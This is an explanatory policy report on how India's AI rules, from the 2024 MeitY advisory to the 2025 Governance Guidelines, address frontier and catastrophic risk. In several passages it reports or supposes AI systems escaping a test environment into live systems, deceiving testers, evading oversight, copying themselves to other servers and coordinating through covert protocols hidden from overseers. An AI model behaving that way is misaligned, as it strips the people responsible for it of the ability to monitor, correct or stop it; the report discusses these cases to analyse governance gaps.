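# How India's AI Governance Treats Frontier and Catastrophic AI Risk

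## Frontier risk and India's position in AI

India has no AI-specific statute. Its government relies on guidelines, existing laws and sector regulators. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on AI policy, and its India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 are not legally binding. In October 2026 the IT minister said that AI's risks now call for a law, but by 6 December the government had not published the consultation paper it had promised.

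For now, India relies heavily on the Information Technology Act of 2000 to govern AI. *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit* (Krishnan, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Pawan Duggal, who called the Act "a pre-AI law" with no clear rules on liability, security or AI-generated content. Duggal said courts have to stretch old provisions to cover new cases.

How well this set-up handles everyday misuse does not show whether it can deal with the most capable AI models and the largest dangers that governments associate with them. Governments worked out a rough vocabulary for those dangers at two summits in 2023 and 2024, and India endorsed it.

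### Frontier models and the kinds of harm

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at its time. A model can therefore leave the category as newer models surpass it, even if it hasn't changed. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses a similarly relative definition, referring to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also includes some narrow systems, built for one kind of task, if their abilities could cause harm. A relative definition works well enough in a declaration, but a regulator would have to set a threshold before enforcing it, and the summit texts contain none.

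Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, such as mass casualties, the failure of critical infrastructure, or the loss of human control over AI systems. A standard example is a model that gives a small armed group enough expert help to produce a biological weapon it could not have made alone.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. AI systems have already acted outside their developers' limits in small ways. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (MK, 2026, *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*). This security incident was not a catastrophe, but it shows the kind of behaviour the term covers.

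Deployment harms, such as deepfakes, discrimination and fraud, come from the use of AI systems in society. A typical case is a fake sexual video of a real person that spreads on social media. Krishnan reported that in February 2026 MeitY ordered platforms to remove AI-generated content within three hours of the authorities flagging it, or within two hours if it is sexual.

The categories overlap. A model that writes convincing phishing messages causes deployment harm when a pensioner loses her savings, and the same ability could help an attacker get into a power grid's control room. The two differ mostly in scale and in whether anyone can repair the damage. A government can count deepfakes, see whether its rule reduced them and amend the rule the next year, but it would be unwise to rely on the same trial and error for engineered pathogens.

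### When a state can act

A government can intervene while an AI model is being trained, when it is released, while people use it, and after it has caused harm.

Training is the earliest stage at which a state can act. It can require a developer to report large training runs, to guard the model against theft, or to stop if dangerous abilities appear. So far, much of what exists at this stage consists of voluntary commitments, which are public promises that carry no legal penalty if a company breaks them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the UK government announced that 16 companies, including firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, had voluntarily agreed not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gained further signatories by February 2025.

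At release, the main tool is pre-release evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the developer makes it available. A state can run the tests itself, ask outsiders to run them, or refuse permission to release the model until it has seen results. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) describes the practice as recent. Before the Bletchley summit, companies only briefed officials on the risks of their models. At the summit, participating companies accepted independent testing, and by June 2024 the UK's new AI Safety Institute had tested five models. The institute had no regulatory powers, while its nearest counterpart in the European Union, the AI Office, could use legal powers under the AI Act.

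Release matters most for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because nobody can recall the copies once they have been downloaded. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can still add a safeguard later or switch the model off.

Rules on use apply to the businesses and people who use a model, such as a bank that scores loan applicants or a platform that carries synthetic video. India's three-hour rule is one example, and its requirement that platforms permanently label AI-generated content is another. The platform must comply regardless of who built the model. Prateek Waghre, a researcher at the Tech Global Institute, told Krishnan that platforms trying to comply will probably take down more content, which would harm Indians' rights. Other experts doubted that the rules would have a widespread impact, since people can make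 and share a deepfake in minutes.

After harm occurs, a state can prosecute, award compensation, investigate what went wrong and order changes. These measures suit limited injuries that can be traced to someone able to pay for them, but they are poorly suited to catastrophes. Although the prospect of a lawsuit may make a developer more careful, no court can compensate for mass casualties, and a company might not survive to pay the award.

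Developers train models and decide when to release them largely in their home countries, but use and harm can happen anywhere. A country without frontier developers therefore has its most direct authority over use and harm, while the case for acting against catastrophic risk is strongest earlier, at training and release. India is in this position on a very large scale.

### A very large user and a modest builder

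In February 2026 OpenAI said more than 100 million people in India used ChatGPT each week. That made India the product's second-largest market after the United States, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI's Second-Largest Market* (2026). By November India had more weekly users than any other country, and its user base had doubled since January, according to Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business. EconoTimes reported his comments to The Economic Times in *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026).

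These figures do not support an estimate of 200 million users, because Singh gave neither a January baseline nor a current total, and the count of 100 million dates from February. The numbers also all come from OpenAI, which has an interest in reporting large ones. The ranking is still informative, because OpenAI can compare its own markets directly.

Much of this use comes from students and programmers. *India is OpenAI's biggest student market globally* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that India has more students on ChatGPT than any other country. When Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru in February 2026, it called India the second-largest market for Claude.ai and said that computer and mathematical tasks made up nearly half of Indian use (Anthropic, 2026). Indian firms are thus building and shipping software with models that neither they nor their government helped train.

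It is less clear how much this audience is worth to the companies. Singh described turning active users into paying subscribers as a challenge, and he did not say how many Indians pay. OpenAI has also agreed to become the first customer of a data centre business owned by Tata Consultancy Services, starting with 100 megawatts of capacity, with room to grow to 1 gigawatt. Servers in India are at least within reach of Indian law, but running a finished model there gives the government no say in how the developer trained it.

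India is a much smaller presence as a builder of AI, and no frontier developer is based there. Indian startups make their own models, and language models made in India were a talking point at New Delhi's February 2026 AI summit. But Krishnan, reporting from the summit, wrote that India was not developing frontier models and that its place in the global race was more modest than the event suggested.

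Some people infer from this that frontier risk is mainly for others to worry about. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) held that, since India is not yet pushing the frontier, wider adoption and its consequences are the more immediate concern. This is sensible as a statement of priorities, because India has so many users that even a rare deployment harm will reach a great many people, and Indian authorities can act on such harms today.

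India's lack of frontier developers is a weaker reason to set aside catastrophic risks. It deprives India of its easiest means of control but leaves the country about as exposed. People in India can use models trained abroad to cause harm, and attackers elsewhere could use them against India. A pathogen released in another country could also spread to India. Indian ministers had accepted much of this reasoning in writing before 2026.

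### What India signed at Bletchley Park and Seoul

The first AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government (2023) announced that the European Union and 28 countries, including India, China and the United States, had endorsed the summit's declaration.

The signatories identified two sources of risk from frontier AI, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which means systems that do something other than what people want. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They said that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through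 measures such as testing and evaluation.

The Bletchley Declaration is looser about what governments themselves would do. Its signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop risk-based policies at home, while accepting that approaches "may differ based on national circumstances". They also gave considerable space to bias, privacy, deceptive content and the needs of developing countries. An Indian official could cite the declaration in support of a policy centred on access and everyday harm, but would have more trouble using it to defend a policy that left out frontier risk altogether, because the signatories called work on that risk "especially urgent".

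India joined only one of the main government texts from the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024. On 21 May, leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They also backed its annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which laid the basis for an international network of AI safety institutes. India is not listed in either text. Both were issued only on behalf of those who attended the leaders' session, so India's absence is poor evidence that it refused to join, but it did leave India outside the network's founding group.

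A day later, ministers from 27 countries, including India, and a representative of the EU issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The statement does not list China, although China took part in the summit in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

The ministers' statement contains the most specific language on frontier risk in the texts that India joined at the two summits. It describes two kinds of severe risk. The first is that a model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The second is that a model might evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, by manipulating and deceiving people, or by copying and adapting itself without permission. This describes loss of control, though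 the statement does not use that term. The ministers also planned to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

Ministers recognised a role in promoting credible outside evaluation of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions". India has no such models, so on a plain reading this does not apply to it at present. But ministers also recognised a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks from the "design, development, deployment and use" of commercially or publicly available frontier models. If this second passage has any effect, it covers the use of foreign models in India, where ChatGPT has more weekly users than in any other country.

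Mohanty and Bharadwaj took India's part in the ministerial statement as a sign of political appetite for its own safety institute. That was a reasonable guess in June 2024, and the government announced one in January 2025. But being willing to support research and testing is less than being ready to impose duties on developers, which the ministers had not promised to do.

### Four questions for each case

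Since then, India's measures have taken very different forms: an advisory, a set of guidelines, an institute, summit pledges, responses to particular incidents and a law still in preparation. They can be compared by asking the same four questions about each.

1. Which risk does the measure name? A document may speak of "safety" throughout and deal only with deepfakes and bias.
2. Whom does it bind? A duty on social media platforms does not touch a company that trains models in California.
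3. At what moment does it act: training, release, use or after harm?
4. What follows if someone ignores it? The answer may be a fine, a blocked service, some embarrassment or nothing.

The Seoul Ministerial Statement names as risks AI that helps people make or use chemical and biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight. It covers every stage from design to use. It does not bind companies or set penalties, so a minister who did nothing to carry it out would break no law.

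## The 2024 advisory that required permission to release untested models

In an advisory on 1 March 2024, MeitY told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested AI models to people in India. The requirement had little legal basis, and most of the advisory was about online content. Two weeks later MeitY issued a replacement that dropped the requirement. On paper, India had briefly gone further than Britain, whose AI Safety Institute could not stop a release.

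### A chatbot's answer about the prime minister

In February 2024 a journalist posted a screenshot on X of a question to Gemini, Google's chatbot: was Prime Minister Narendra Modi a fascist? According to Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*, Gemini replied that he was "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist" and listed reasons, among them the Hindu nationalist ideology of his party, the BJP. The Wire (2024) described the question as "answered with certainty", which is hard to square with that wording. The journalist's complaint was about unequal treatment, since Gemini had given no clear answer to similar questions about Donald Trump and another foreign leader. (Reports disagree on whether the other leader was Xi Jinping or Volodymyr Zelenskyy.)

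Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for electronics and IT, responded on X by 23 February. Deccan Herald (2024) reported that he called the answers "direct violations of Rule 3(1)(b)" of India's rules for online intermediaries and said they also violated criminal law.

The advisory came a week later. It does not mention Gemini, so the evidence for a link is the timing and the minister's remarks. MeitY had already sent platforms an advisory on deepfakes in November 2023 and another on their general duties in December, as Sinha (2024) recounted in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*. *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), by the law firm AZB & Partners, cites media reports that the March recommendations grew out of talks within the ministry on a planned Digital India Act. The Gemini incident probably hastened an advisory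 that officials would have issued in some form anyway, though perhaps without the clause on permission.

### What the two texts required

Both advisories are based on the law of intermediaries, which are services that receive, store or transmit electronic records for others. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post. To keep this protection, known as safe harbour, an intermediary must take the precautions set out in the IT Rules of 2021. Rule 3(1)(b) lists the material it must make reasonable efforts to keep off its service, including obscenity, impersonation, misinformation, malware and threats to national security. In February 2024 the government told the upper house of Parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2024), that an intermediary that fails to follow the rules automatically loses safe harbour.

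The first column below lists the requirements in MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), the advisory of 1 March. The second lists those in the advisory that replaced it, as described by AZB & Partners and by the compliance company Lexplosion in *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries*.

| Subject | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
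|---|---|---|
| Unlawful content | Platforms must ensure that AI on their services does not let users share material listed in Rule 3(1)(b) or breach the IT Act | Same duty |
| Bias and elections | Platforms must not permit bias or discrimination, or threaten the integrity of elections, through AI or otherwise | Same duty |
| Under-tested or unreliable models | Explicit government permission, and a label warning that output may be unreliable; a consent pop-up is optional | Label only; a pop-up or an equivalent is optional |
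| Terms of service | Platforms must tell users what happens if they deal in unlawful material | Same duty |
| Synthetic media | A label or permanent identifier on material that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake | Same duty |
| Penalties | A warning that breaches of the IT Act or Rules may lead to prosecution | Same warning |
| Timing | Immediate compliance, and a report to MeitY within 15 days | Immediate compliance, no report |

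MeitY replaced the advisory a day before the reports were due. It dropped the permission and reporting requirements, kept nearly everything else, and widened the advisory in places. AZB & Partners read the new duty on unlawful content as covering all other laws in force, not only the IT Act and Rules.

The labelling clause changed too. The version that Deccan Herald quoted covers "foundational" models and "further development on such models", so a company that adapts somebody else's base model would have to label the result. The new text also clarifies the original phrase "under-testing", which could describe a model still in trials or one tested too little, by changing it to "under-tested". Neither text defines how much testing is enough.

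### Whom the ministers said it covered

MeitY addressed both advisories to all "intermediaries" and "platforms". Neither the Act nor the Rules defines "platform", and within days ministers were publicly explaining whom they had meant to cover.

On 4 March Chandrasekhar wrote on X that only "significant" and large platforms would need permission and that the advisory would not apply to start-ups. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister in charge of MeitY, said the advisory applied to social media platforms and that those working in healthcare or agriculture were exempt. The Wire reported that he also said it was not a "regulatory framework".

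The nearest legal category is the "significant social media intermediary", which has a threshold of 5 million registered users in India, according to the lawyer Tripathy's *Analysis* (2024). MeitY sent the replacement advisory to eight such companies, according to Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024). But MeitY never wrote the ministers' limits into the text, and Tripathy advised every intermediary to heed the document until the ministry formally clarified it.

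This narrowing reassured start-ups, but it may also have exempted OpenAI, one of the leading frontier developers. A social media intermediary is a service that mainly lets users interact with one another. Google qualifies through YouTube, but a company whose main product is a chatbot fits the definition poorly because its users talk to a model rather than to one another. Tripathy treated ChatGPT as a general intermediary, which would have put OpenAI within the advisory as written, but OpenAI probably fell outside the advisory as ministers explained it.

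### Why lawyers and start-ups objected

The advisory's subject line refers to the IT Act and the IT Rules, but the advisory cites no provision that lets the government require permission to release a model. Sinha argued that an advisory cannot create that power, because advisories have no statutory force and only explain existing legal requirements.

Much of the advisory explained existing duties. Platforms already had to act against impersonation and false information, and Tripathy warned that a company that ignored those parts could breach Rule 3 itself, whatever the advisory's status. Other parts went beyond the rule. Rule 3(1)(b) requires "reasonable efforts", while MeitY told platforms to "ensure" that AI did not permit unlawful content, which is a much harder standard to meet for a system that produces unpredictable text. The advisory also covered bias, which is not on the rule's list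 of prohibited material.

The permission clause had the weakest legal basis. Tripathy called it arguably an overreach, since it would have created a licensing system that the Act does not empower MeitY to run. AZB & Partners concluded that even the milder replacement advisory was not binding, and noted that Vaishnaw had publicly said the same.

Chandrasekhar defended the clause as a service to companies. He wrote that permission, labels and disclosure to users were an "insurance policy to platforms who can otherwise be sued by consumers". Sinha asked what law let the government offer such protection to a platform that might be breaking the law, and why start-ups should go without it if the insurance was real. These are good questions, because a permission that no statute recognises would give a company little protection in court.

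Developers had more practical complaints. Hasgeek's *AI ecosystem feedback on MeitY’s Advisory* collected the concerns of developers, founders, lawyers and policy analysts in The Fifth Elephant, an Indian technology community. They did not know which office to apply to or how, had no standard for testing a model for bias or unreliability, and were unsure whether a minister's posts on X had legal effect. They asked MeitY to extend the deadline, consult the public and issue official clarifications. Tripathy added that India had no certification scheme or recognised laboratory for such testing, and that even the most widely used AI tools make errors. The term "unreliable" could therefore apply to every chatbot on the market if read literally.

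Some start-ups also told the press that the advisory would shut them out, because only giant corporations could pay for testing and approval. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW (2024). Almost any licensing regime would raise this worry about cost, and exempting less capable models or smaller companies could address much of it. However, MeitY could not have fixed the missing legal basis by drafting the advisory more carefully.

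### A frontier-safety measure in form only

Requiring permission is the strictest kind of check before release, because officials can refuse. Vaishnaw summarized the advisory as "test your model before launching", advice that is common in papers on frontier safety. Chandrasekhar had spoken at the Bletchley Park summit four months before the advisory.

The advisory addresses none of that summit's main concerns. MeitY named unlawful content, bias, threats to elections, misinformation and deepfakes, all of which are harms that arise once a model is in use. It did not mention models that help people make biological weapons or that evade human oversight. The most relevant part was its reference to Rule 3(1)(b), which lists malware and threats to national security. Under that rule, a platform would have had to stop its users from sharing a computer virus that an AI model wrote. That duty applies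 to material already in circulation and does not settle whether anyone should release a model that can write such a virus.

The permission clause was also poorly suited to catching dangerous models, because it applied to untested or unreliable models regardless of their capability. A small firm's error-prone translation tool would have needed permission, while a frontier model that its developer had tested extensively and found reliable arguably would not, even though reliability would make the model more useful to someone trying to make a pathogen. Because the clause applied only when a company offered a model to users in India, it did not cover training or the theft of model weights.

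Because officials could refuse permission, they could perhaps have asked developers about dangerous abilities, but they had no agreed tests to request, and India did not yet have a safety institute to judge the answers. Tripathy contrasted the Indian approach with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which created no licences but required developers to disclose safety test results to the US government. The American order appeared to demand less of companies, but officials would have learned more about frontier models from it than from a permission system with no testing standard.

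### What MeitY could do without a statute

Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, took the reversal as evidence of the government's agility. Sinha, writing before the withdrawal, was more critical and compared the advisory to a draft encryption policy from 2015. The government withdrew that draft within a month of publishing it and blamed a junior officer for the drafting. Both views have merit. MeitY could issue an advisory within days of a controversy because it needed no vote in Parliament and no consultation. For the same reason, it had no settled rule to defend once companies protested. AZB & Partners presumed that industry concerns had prompted the change.

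An advisory without legal force can still influence companies. Large platforms depend on safe harbour, and MeitY had reminded them that they could face prosecution. Tripathy expected platforms to pass this pressure on by requesting warranties, audits and promises to cover losses from the developers of the models they used, so a foreign developer with no direct duty under Indian law might have had to show its tests to an Indian customer. But this pressure depends on the platform's own risk under existing law, and the critics could find no provision that made it unlawful to release a model without permission.

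Parliament next raised the subject in July 2024, when a member of the lower house asked about the harms of generative AI, plans for a regulatory framework, and whether an open-source policy would allow scrutiny of large language models. MeitY's reply, *Harms of Generative Artificail Intelligence* (2024), relied on the IT Rules, the loss of safe harbour and the data protection law of 2023. It did not mention prior permission or answer the question about open-source models. The Guidelines of 2025 favoured voluntary measures.

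In 2026 the ministry proposed a draft Rule 3(4) that would require intermediaries to comply with any written advisory, direction or guideline it issues to implement their existing duties (quoted in Amnesty International's *Submission on Draft Amendments to the Information Technology*, 2026). Compliance would become part of the due diligence that section 79 requires, so a platform that ignored an advisory could lose its safe harbour. Amnesty called for the draft's withdrawal, objecting that such documents do not receive the scrutiny that laws do and that the draft does not specify whether the ministry must publish them.

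Even this rule would not have given the March 2024 permission clause legal force. The draft requires every advisory to state its legal basis and be consistent with the Act and the Rules, and lawyers had found no basis for requiring permission. The draft also binds only intermediaries, so a developer that supplies models to platforms but is not itself an intermediary would still have no direct obligations to MeitY under it.

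## What the 2025 AI Governance Guidelines say about loss of control

MeitY released the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, a general policy on AI, on 5 November 2025, twenty months after dropping its permission requirement. The guidelines list loss of control among six categories of risk and include a short subsection on preventing it. The safeguards suit AI systems that Indian organisations run, especially in critical sectors, but give India no say over a model that a foreign company is still developing.

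MeitY formed a committee in July 2025 to rework an earlier draft that had drawn more than 2,500 submissions, and then published the committee's recommendations as national guidelines. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, chaired the committee. Its members included officials, a Microsoft researcher, a technology lawyer and Amlan Mohanty, who co-wrote *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*.

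### Loss of control among the six risks

The committee sorted the risks of AI into these categories:

1. Malicious use, such as deepfakes, attacks with AI tools, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from.
2. Bias and discrimination, for instance a hiring decision that relies on inaccurate data.
3. Transparency failures, such as training a model on personal data without consent.
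4. Systemic risks, including disruption from market concentration or geopolitical instability.
5. Loss of control over AI systems, "which could disrupt public order and safety".
6. Threats to national security, among them disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons.

The guidelines give an example for each of their six risk categories except loss of control, and the glossary does not define the term. The document's ten-point overview lists the other five risks but omits loss of control.

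The most vivid warning appears in a passage on foresight. The committee observed that AI agents, systems that act on their own towards a goal, were starting to work together. It warned that advanced systems "may create covert protocols" or collaborate in ways that worsen security threats, spread disinformation and "cause disruptive loss of control". This is a more serious worry than faulty software because it involves systems that hide their communications from the people responsible for them. Ministers at Seoul described a similar danger, in which a model evades oversight by deceiving people.

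To deal with loss of control, the committee called for monitoring standards, audit trails and human involvement in critical decisions. It also recommended foresight research and simulation exercises, but only as India's AI ecosystem matures. The action plan lists scenario planning and new laws for "emerging risks and capabilities" as long-term items, but does not define "long-term".

### The safeguards

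The guidelines' subsection on mitigating loss of control is based on the premise that AI systems can change in ways that are hard to predict. Its main safeguard is a "human in the loop" at critical decision points, a person who can review, override or supplement the system's output before it causes harm. For systems that act too fast for this, such as those used in high-speed trading, the guidelines suggest automated checks, built-in constraints and circuit breakers, which halt a system when it crosses a set limit. They also recommend, particularly for critical sectors, regular monitoring and testing, procedures for reporting problems, and audit trails, which are records that let an investigator reconstruct what a system did.

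These are sensible engineering controls, but they work better against systems that fail by mistake than against the covert coordination described in the foresight passage. A reviewer cannot override a message she never sees, and an audit trail covers only logged channels. The committee did not explain how an operator would detect a covert protocol. The Guidelines list a RAND report on emergency response to loss-of-control incidents among their references, but they contain no emergency plan and put nobody in charge of responding to one.

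In one place, the committee recommended that the government "require" human oversight and other safeguards against loss of control, especially in critical infrastructure, whereas it wrote "encourage" for most voluntary measures. The government's summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), uses "mandating". However, the requirement is missing from both the action plan and the list of good practices for industry. The requirement would have to come from a sector regulator, such as the Reserve Bank of India in finance, using powers it already holds.

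### Governing applications and not the technology

The committee wrote that India's general approach is to govern the applications of AI through sector regulators and "not to regulate the underlying technology itself". A financial regulator, for example, can control how banks use a model to assess borrowers, but nobody regulates the model itself. This works reasonably well when the danger comes from how a model is used, but poorly for abilities that are dangerous before anyone has applied the model to anything, such as skill at deceiving testers.

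The committee did not follow this division completely. It wanted amendments to the Information Technology Act to define the duties of developers and of the businesses and people who use their models. It favoured liability that varied with a company's function, the level of risk and the care the company took. It also wanted regulators to understand how developers obtain and use data and computing power. Legal duties for developers would be consistent with these views.

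The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". However, the Guidelines do not estimate how likely or severe any of the six risks is, and the action plan lists an Indian risk assessment framework as something still to be developed. An annexure supports the conclusion by matching seven harms to existing laws: sexual imagery of children, impersonation, misuse of personal data, misleading advertisements, copyright infringement, market manipulation and discrimination in hiring. The committee made a fair case that Indian law can deal with these harms, but did not try to show that it can deal with loss of control.

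"Innovation over Restraint", one of the seven guiding principles, or sutras, gives responsible innovation priority over caution, "all other things being equal". Read literally, this is a tie-breaker, so it would not stop a regulator from restricting a model that posed a serious risk of catastrophe, since other things would then not be equal. Under another sutra, "People First", humans should have final control over AI systems as far as possible. The principles therefore leave room for strict rules on frontier models, though the document as a whole does little to encourage officials to write them.

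Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, presented the policy to the Rajya Sabha on 19 December 2025. According to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), he said that a "horizontal" law covering all sectors was not necessary at that stage. He also said that the Guidelines create no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies in statute. The release's title is hard to reconcile with this, because a non-binding document cannot forbid a deployment and the committee did not define "high-risk". The risks he named were bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency, but not loss of control.

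The government's position on an AI law lasted less than a year, until the IT minister changed course in October 2026. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported the change.

### Voluntary measures and how they could become mandatory

The committee relied mainly on voluntary measures, such as codes of practice, technical standards, public commitments and audits, instead of a new law. It argued that these measures adapt quickly as risks change and spare a young industry heavy compliance costs. It gave the G7's code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI as an example of a commitment, and this is the closest the Guidelines come to a standard for frontier developers. The Guidelines do not mention the safety commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul.

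The committee suggested four incentives for companies to take part: government certification or endorsement, technical help, venture capital for responsible firms, and access to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials with some legal immunity. These would matter more to an Indian start-up than to a large American laboratory that already has customers and capital.

The committee also listed ways to hold companies to their promises without legal penalties. Companies could publish the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Rivals and civil society could report violations, and parliamentary committees could question executives. Under Part 4 of the document, anyone developing or deploying AI in India should publish reports on the risks to Indian individuals and society, and share sensitive material with regulators in confidence. A frontier developer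 that did this thoroughly would give Indian officials useful information, but no rule requires it.

As the industry matures, regulators may turn some of these measures into mandatory minimum requirements. The committee did not define maturity or name an event that would trigger the change. This is a weakness for frontier risk, because a foreign model can become dangerous while India's industry is still young. A capability threshold would have tied the change to what models can do, which is the source of the danger.

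The draft 2026 IT rule on MeitY's written advisories is one way voluntary measures could become mandatory. AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026) lists codes of practice and guidelines among the documents the rule would cover, so a platform could lose safe harbour for ignoring a code that began as optional. The threat of losing safe harbour would have less force against companies that make AI models, because the committee thought that many systems that generate content probably do not qualify for it anyway.

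### A database of incidents without penalties

The committee recommended a national database of AI incidents to show which harms AI causes in India, how often and why. Sector regulators and other authorised bodies could keep local databases in a common format, and the national system would draw on them. Organisations would report their own failures in confidence and "without the threat of penalties". Officials could add classified intelligence about cyberattacks and AI-enabled disinformation and use the results to protect telecom networks, energy grids and nuclear plants.

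Removing penalties makes sense where the main difficulty is finding out that something went wrong. A hospital whose diagnostic tool has misread scans has a reason to keep quiet if it could be punished for the error. A reporting duty with legal protection for those who comply could also have encouraged candour, and it would have covered companies that prefer not to report.

India already requires organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours to CERT-In, the national agency for such incidents, and to keep logs for 180 days. The annexures to the Guidelines apply these rules to AI systems in cloud services and critical infrastructure. An organisation must therefore tell CERT-In if an intruder tampers with an AI system it runs, but reporting to the proposed database would be optional if the system goes wrong by itself.

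The document also contains two definitions of an incident. The main text uses the OECD's, which requires an event to lead to a specific harm. The glossary's definition is wider and includes unpredictable behaviour that could cause harm. If a developer finds during testing that a model has tried to copy itself to another server, and stops it in time, that is an incident under the glossary's definition but not the OECD's. The difference matters because near misses like this are some of the best warnings of loss of control.

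### What the Guidelines leave out

The guidelines' main text, action plan, practical guidance and annexures contain none of the usual tools for governing frontier models and do not discuss biological or chemical weapons.

| Subject | Nearest provision |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards | Safeguards in proportion to the risk of an application, with no threshold for models |
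| A duty of pre-release evaluation | Voluntary publication of test results, and testing by the IndiaAI Safety Institute, to which no developer must submit a model |
| Reporting of computing power used in training | Subsidised access to more than 38,000 processors for Indian researchers and companies |
| Biological and chemical weapons | A mention of biotechnology as an example of technology with both good and harmful uses |

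The omission of weapons is the hardest to explain. India and other countries had named two severe risks at Seoul, weapons and loss of human oversight, and the committee took up only the second. Weapons would have fitted easily into its categories for malicious use or national security.

The committee's survey of foreign approaches mentions Australian proposals for mandatory guardrails on general-purpose models. For India, however, it advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences "unless deemed necessary", which is close to a rejection of the March 2024 advisory. It also told them to prioritise "real and present harm or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being". A regulator could rely on those words to act before anyone released an engineered pathogen, since the pathogen would already be a threat to life, but the document contains no instruction to do so.

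### The safeguards applied to a power grid and an unreleased model

The Ministry of Power described "self-healing" grids, in which an AI system reroutes electricity around faults, in evidence to the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology (*Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*, 2026). Many of the uses already in place are more modest. One company uses AI to forecast its solar output, and another uses it to find damaged power lines in photographs, with an accuracy of 50 to 80 percent depending on the type of defect.

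Human review works on the grid when there is time for it. An engineer can check the system's plan to take a line out of service tomorrow, but she cannot approve its response to a short circuit, which must come within a fraction of a second.

Automatic limits can cover some of those fast decisions, for example by stopping the system from overloading any single line. They fail if a series of permitted steps together cause a wider failure. Halting the system can also be dangerous. An exchange can suspend trading for a few minutes with little harm, but a grid needs another controller to take over at once.

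The operator can test the system in a simulator and monitor it in use, but neither will show how it behaves in conditions nobody foresaw. After a blackout, audit trails would help engineers find the cause and prevent another one.

Indian authorities can also enforce safeguards on the power grid. In August 2026 the Central Electricity Authority issued binding cyber security rules for the power sector, which take effect on 1 April 2027. They include duties to report incidents and isolate systems (Dey, *CEA Notifies Cybersecurity Norms for Power Plants, ESS of Over 50 MW*, 2026). The rules apply to organisations that run control systems linked to the grid, with a threshold of 50 megawatts for generating companies (Indian Infrastructure, *CEA notifies CEA (Cyber Security in Power Sector) Regulations, 2026*, 2026). The committee wanted this approach, in which a specialist body sets rules for its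 own sector. But because the rules are about cyber security, they may not cover an AI controller that misjudges a fault when there has been no attack.

Suppose a laboratory in California has trained, but not released, a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems and sometimes misleads its testers.

The company's staff make the critical decisions here: whether to continue training the model, whether to let it work on the company's own systems, and whether to release it. The guidance for industry does not apply to them because it is addressed to people who develop or deploy AI in India. Even inside the laboratory, human review may be unreliable if the model can mislead the reviewers.

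Only the company that develops the model can install a circuit breaker, such as one that disconnects the model from the internet after suspicious activity. It would be of little use once a thief, or the model itself, had copied the model's parameters to another machine. The company may monitor and test the model carefully, but the audit trail is on its own servers and no provision entitles an Indian agency to the test and monitoring results. The company could report a near miss to an Indian database, but it would have little reason to do so if nobody in India had been harmed.

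The safeguards start to apply when the Indian grid operator installs the model. The operator can restrict what its own copy does, but it cannot undo the training. Those restrictions also do not bind an attacker abroad who uses the same model against the grid, so the operator would have to rely on its ordinary cyber defences.

### Whether to wait for Indian evidence

The committee wanted India's system for classifying risk to reflect "real-world evidence of harm". Mohanty had made a similar recommendation in a 2025 paper for CeRAI, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, and named loss of control as one factor in the classification.

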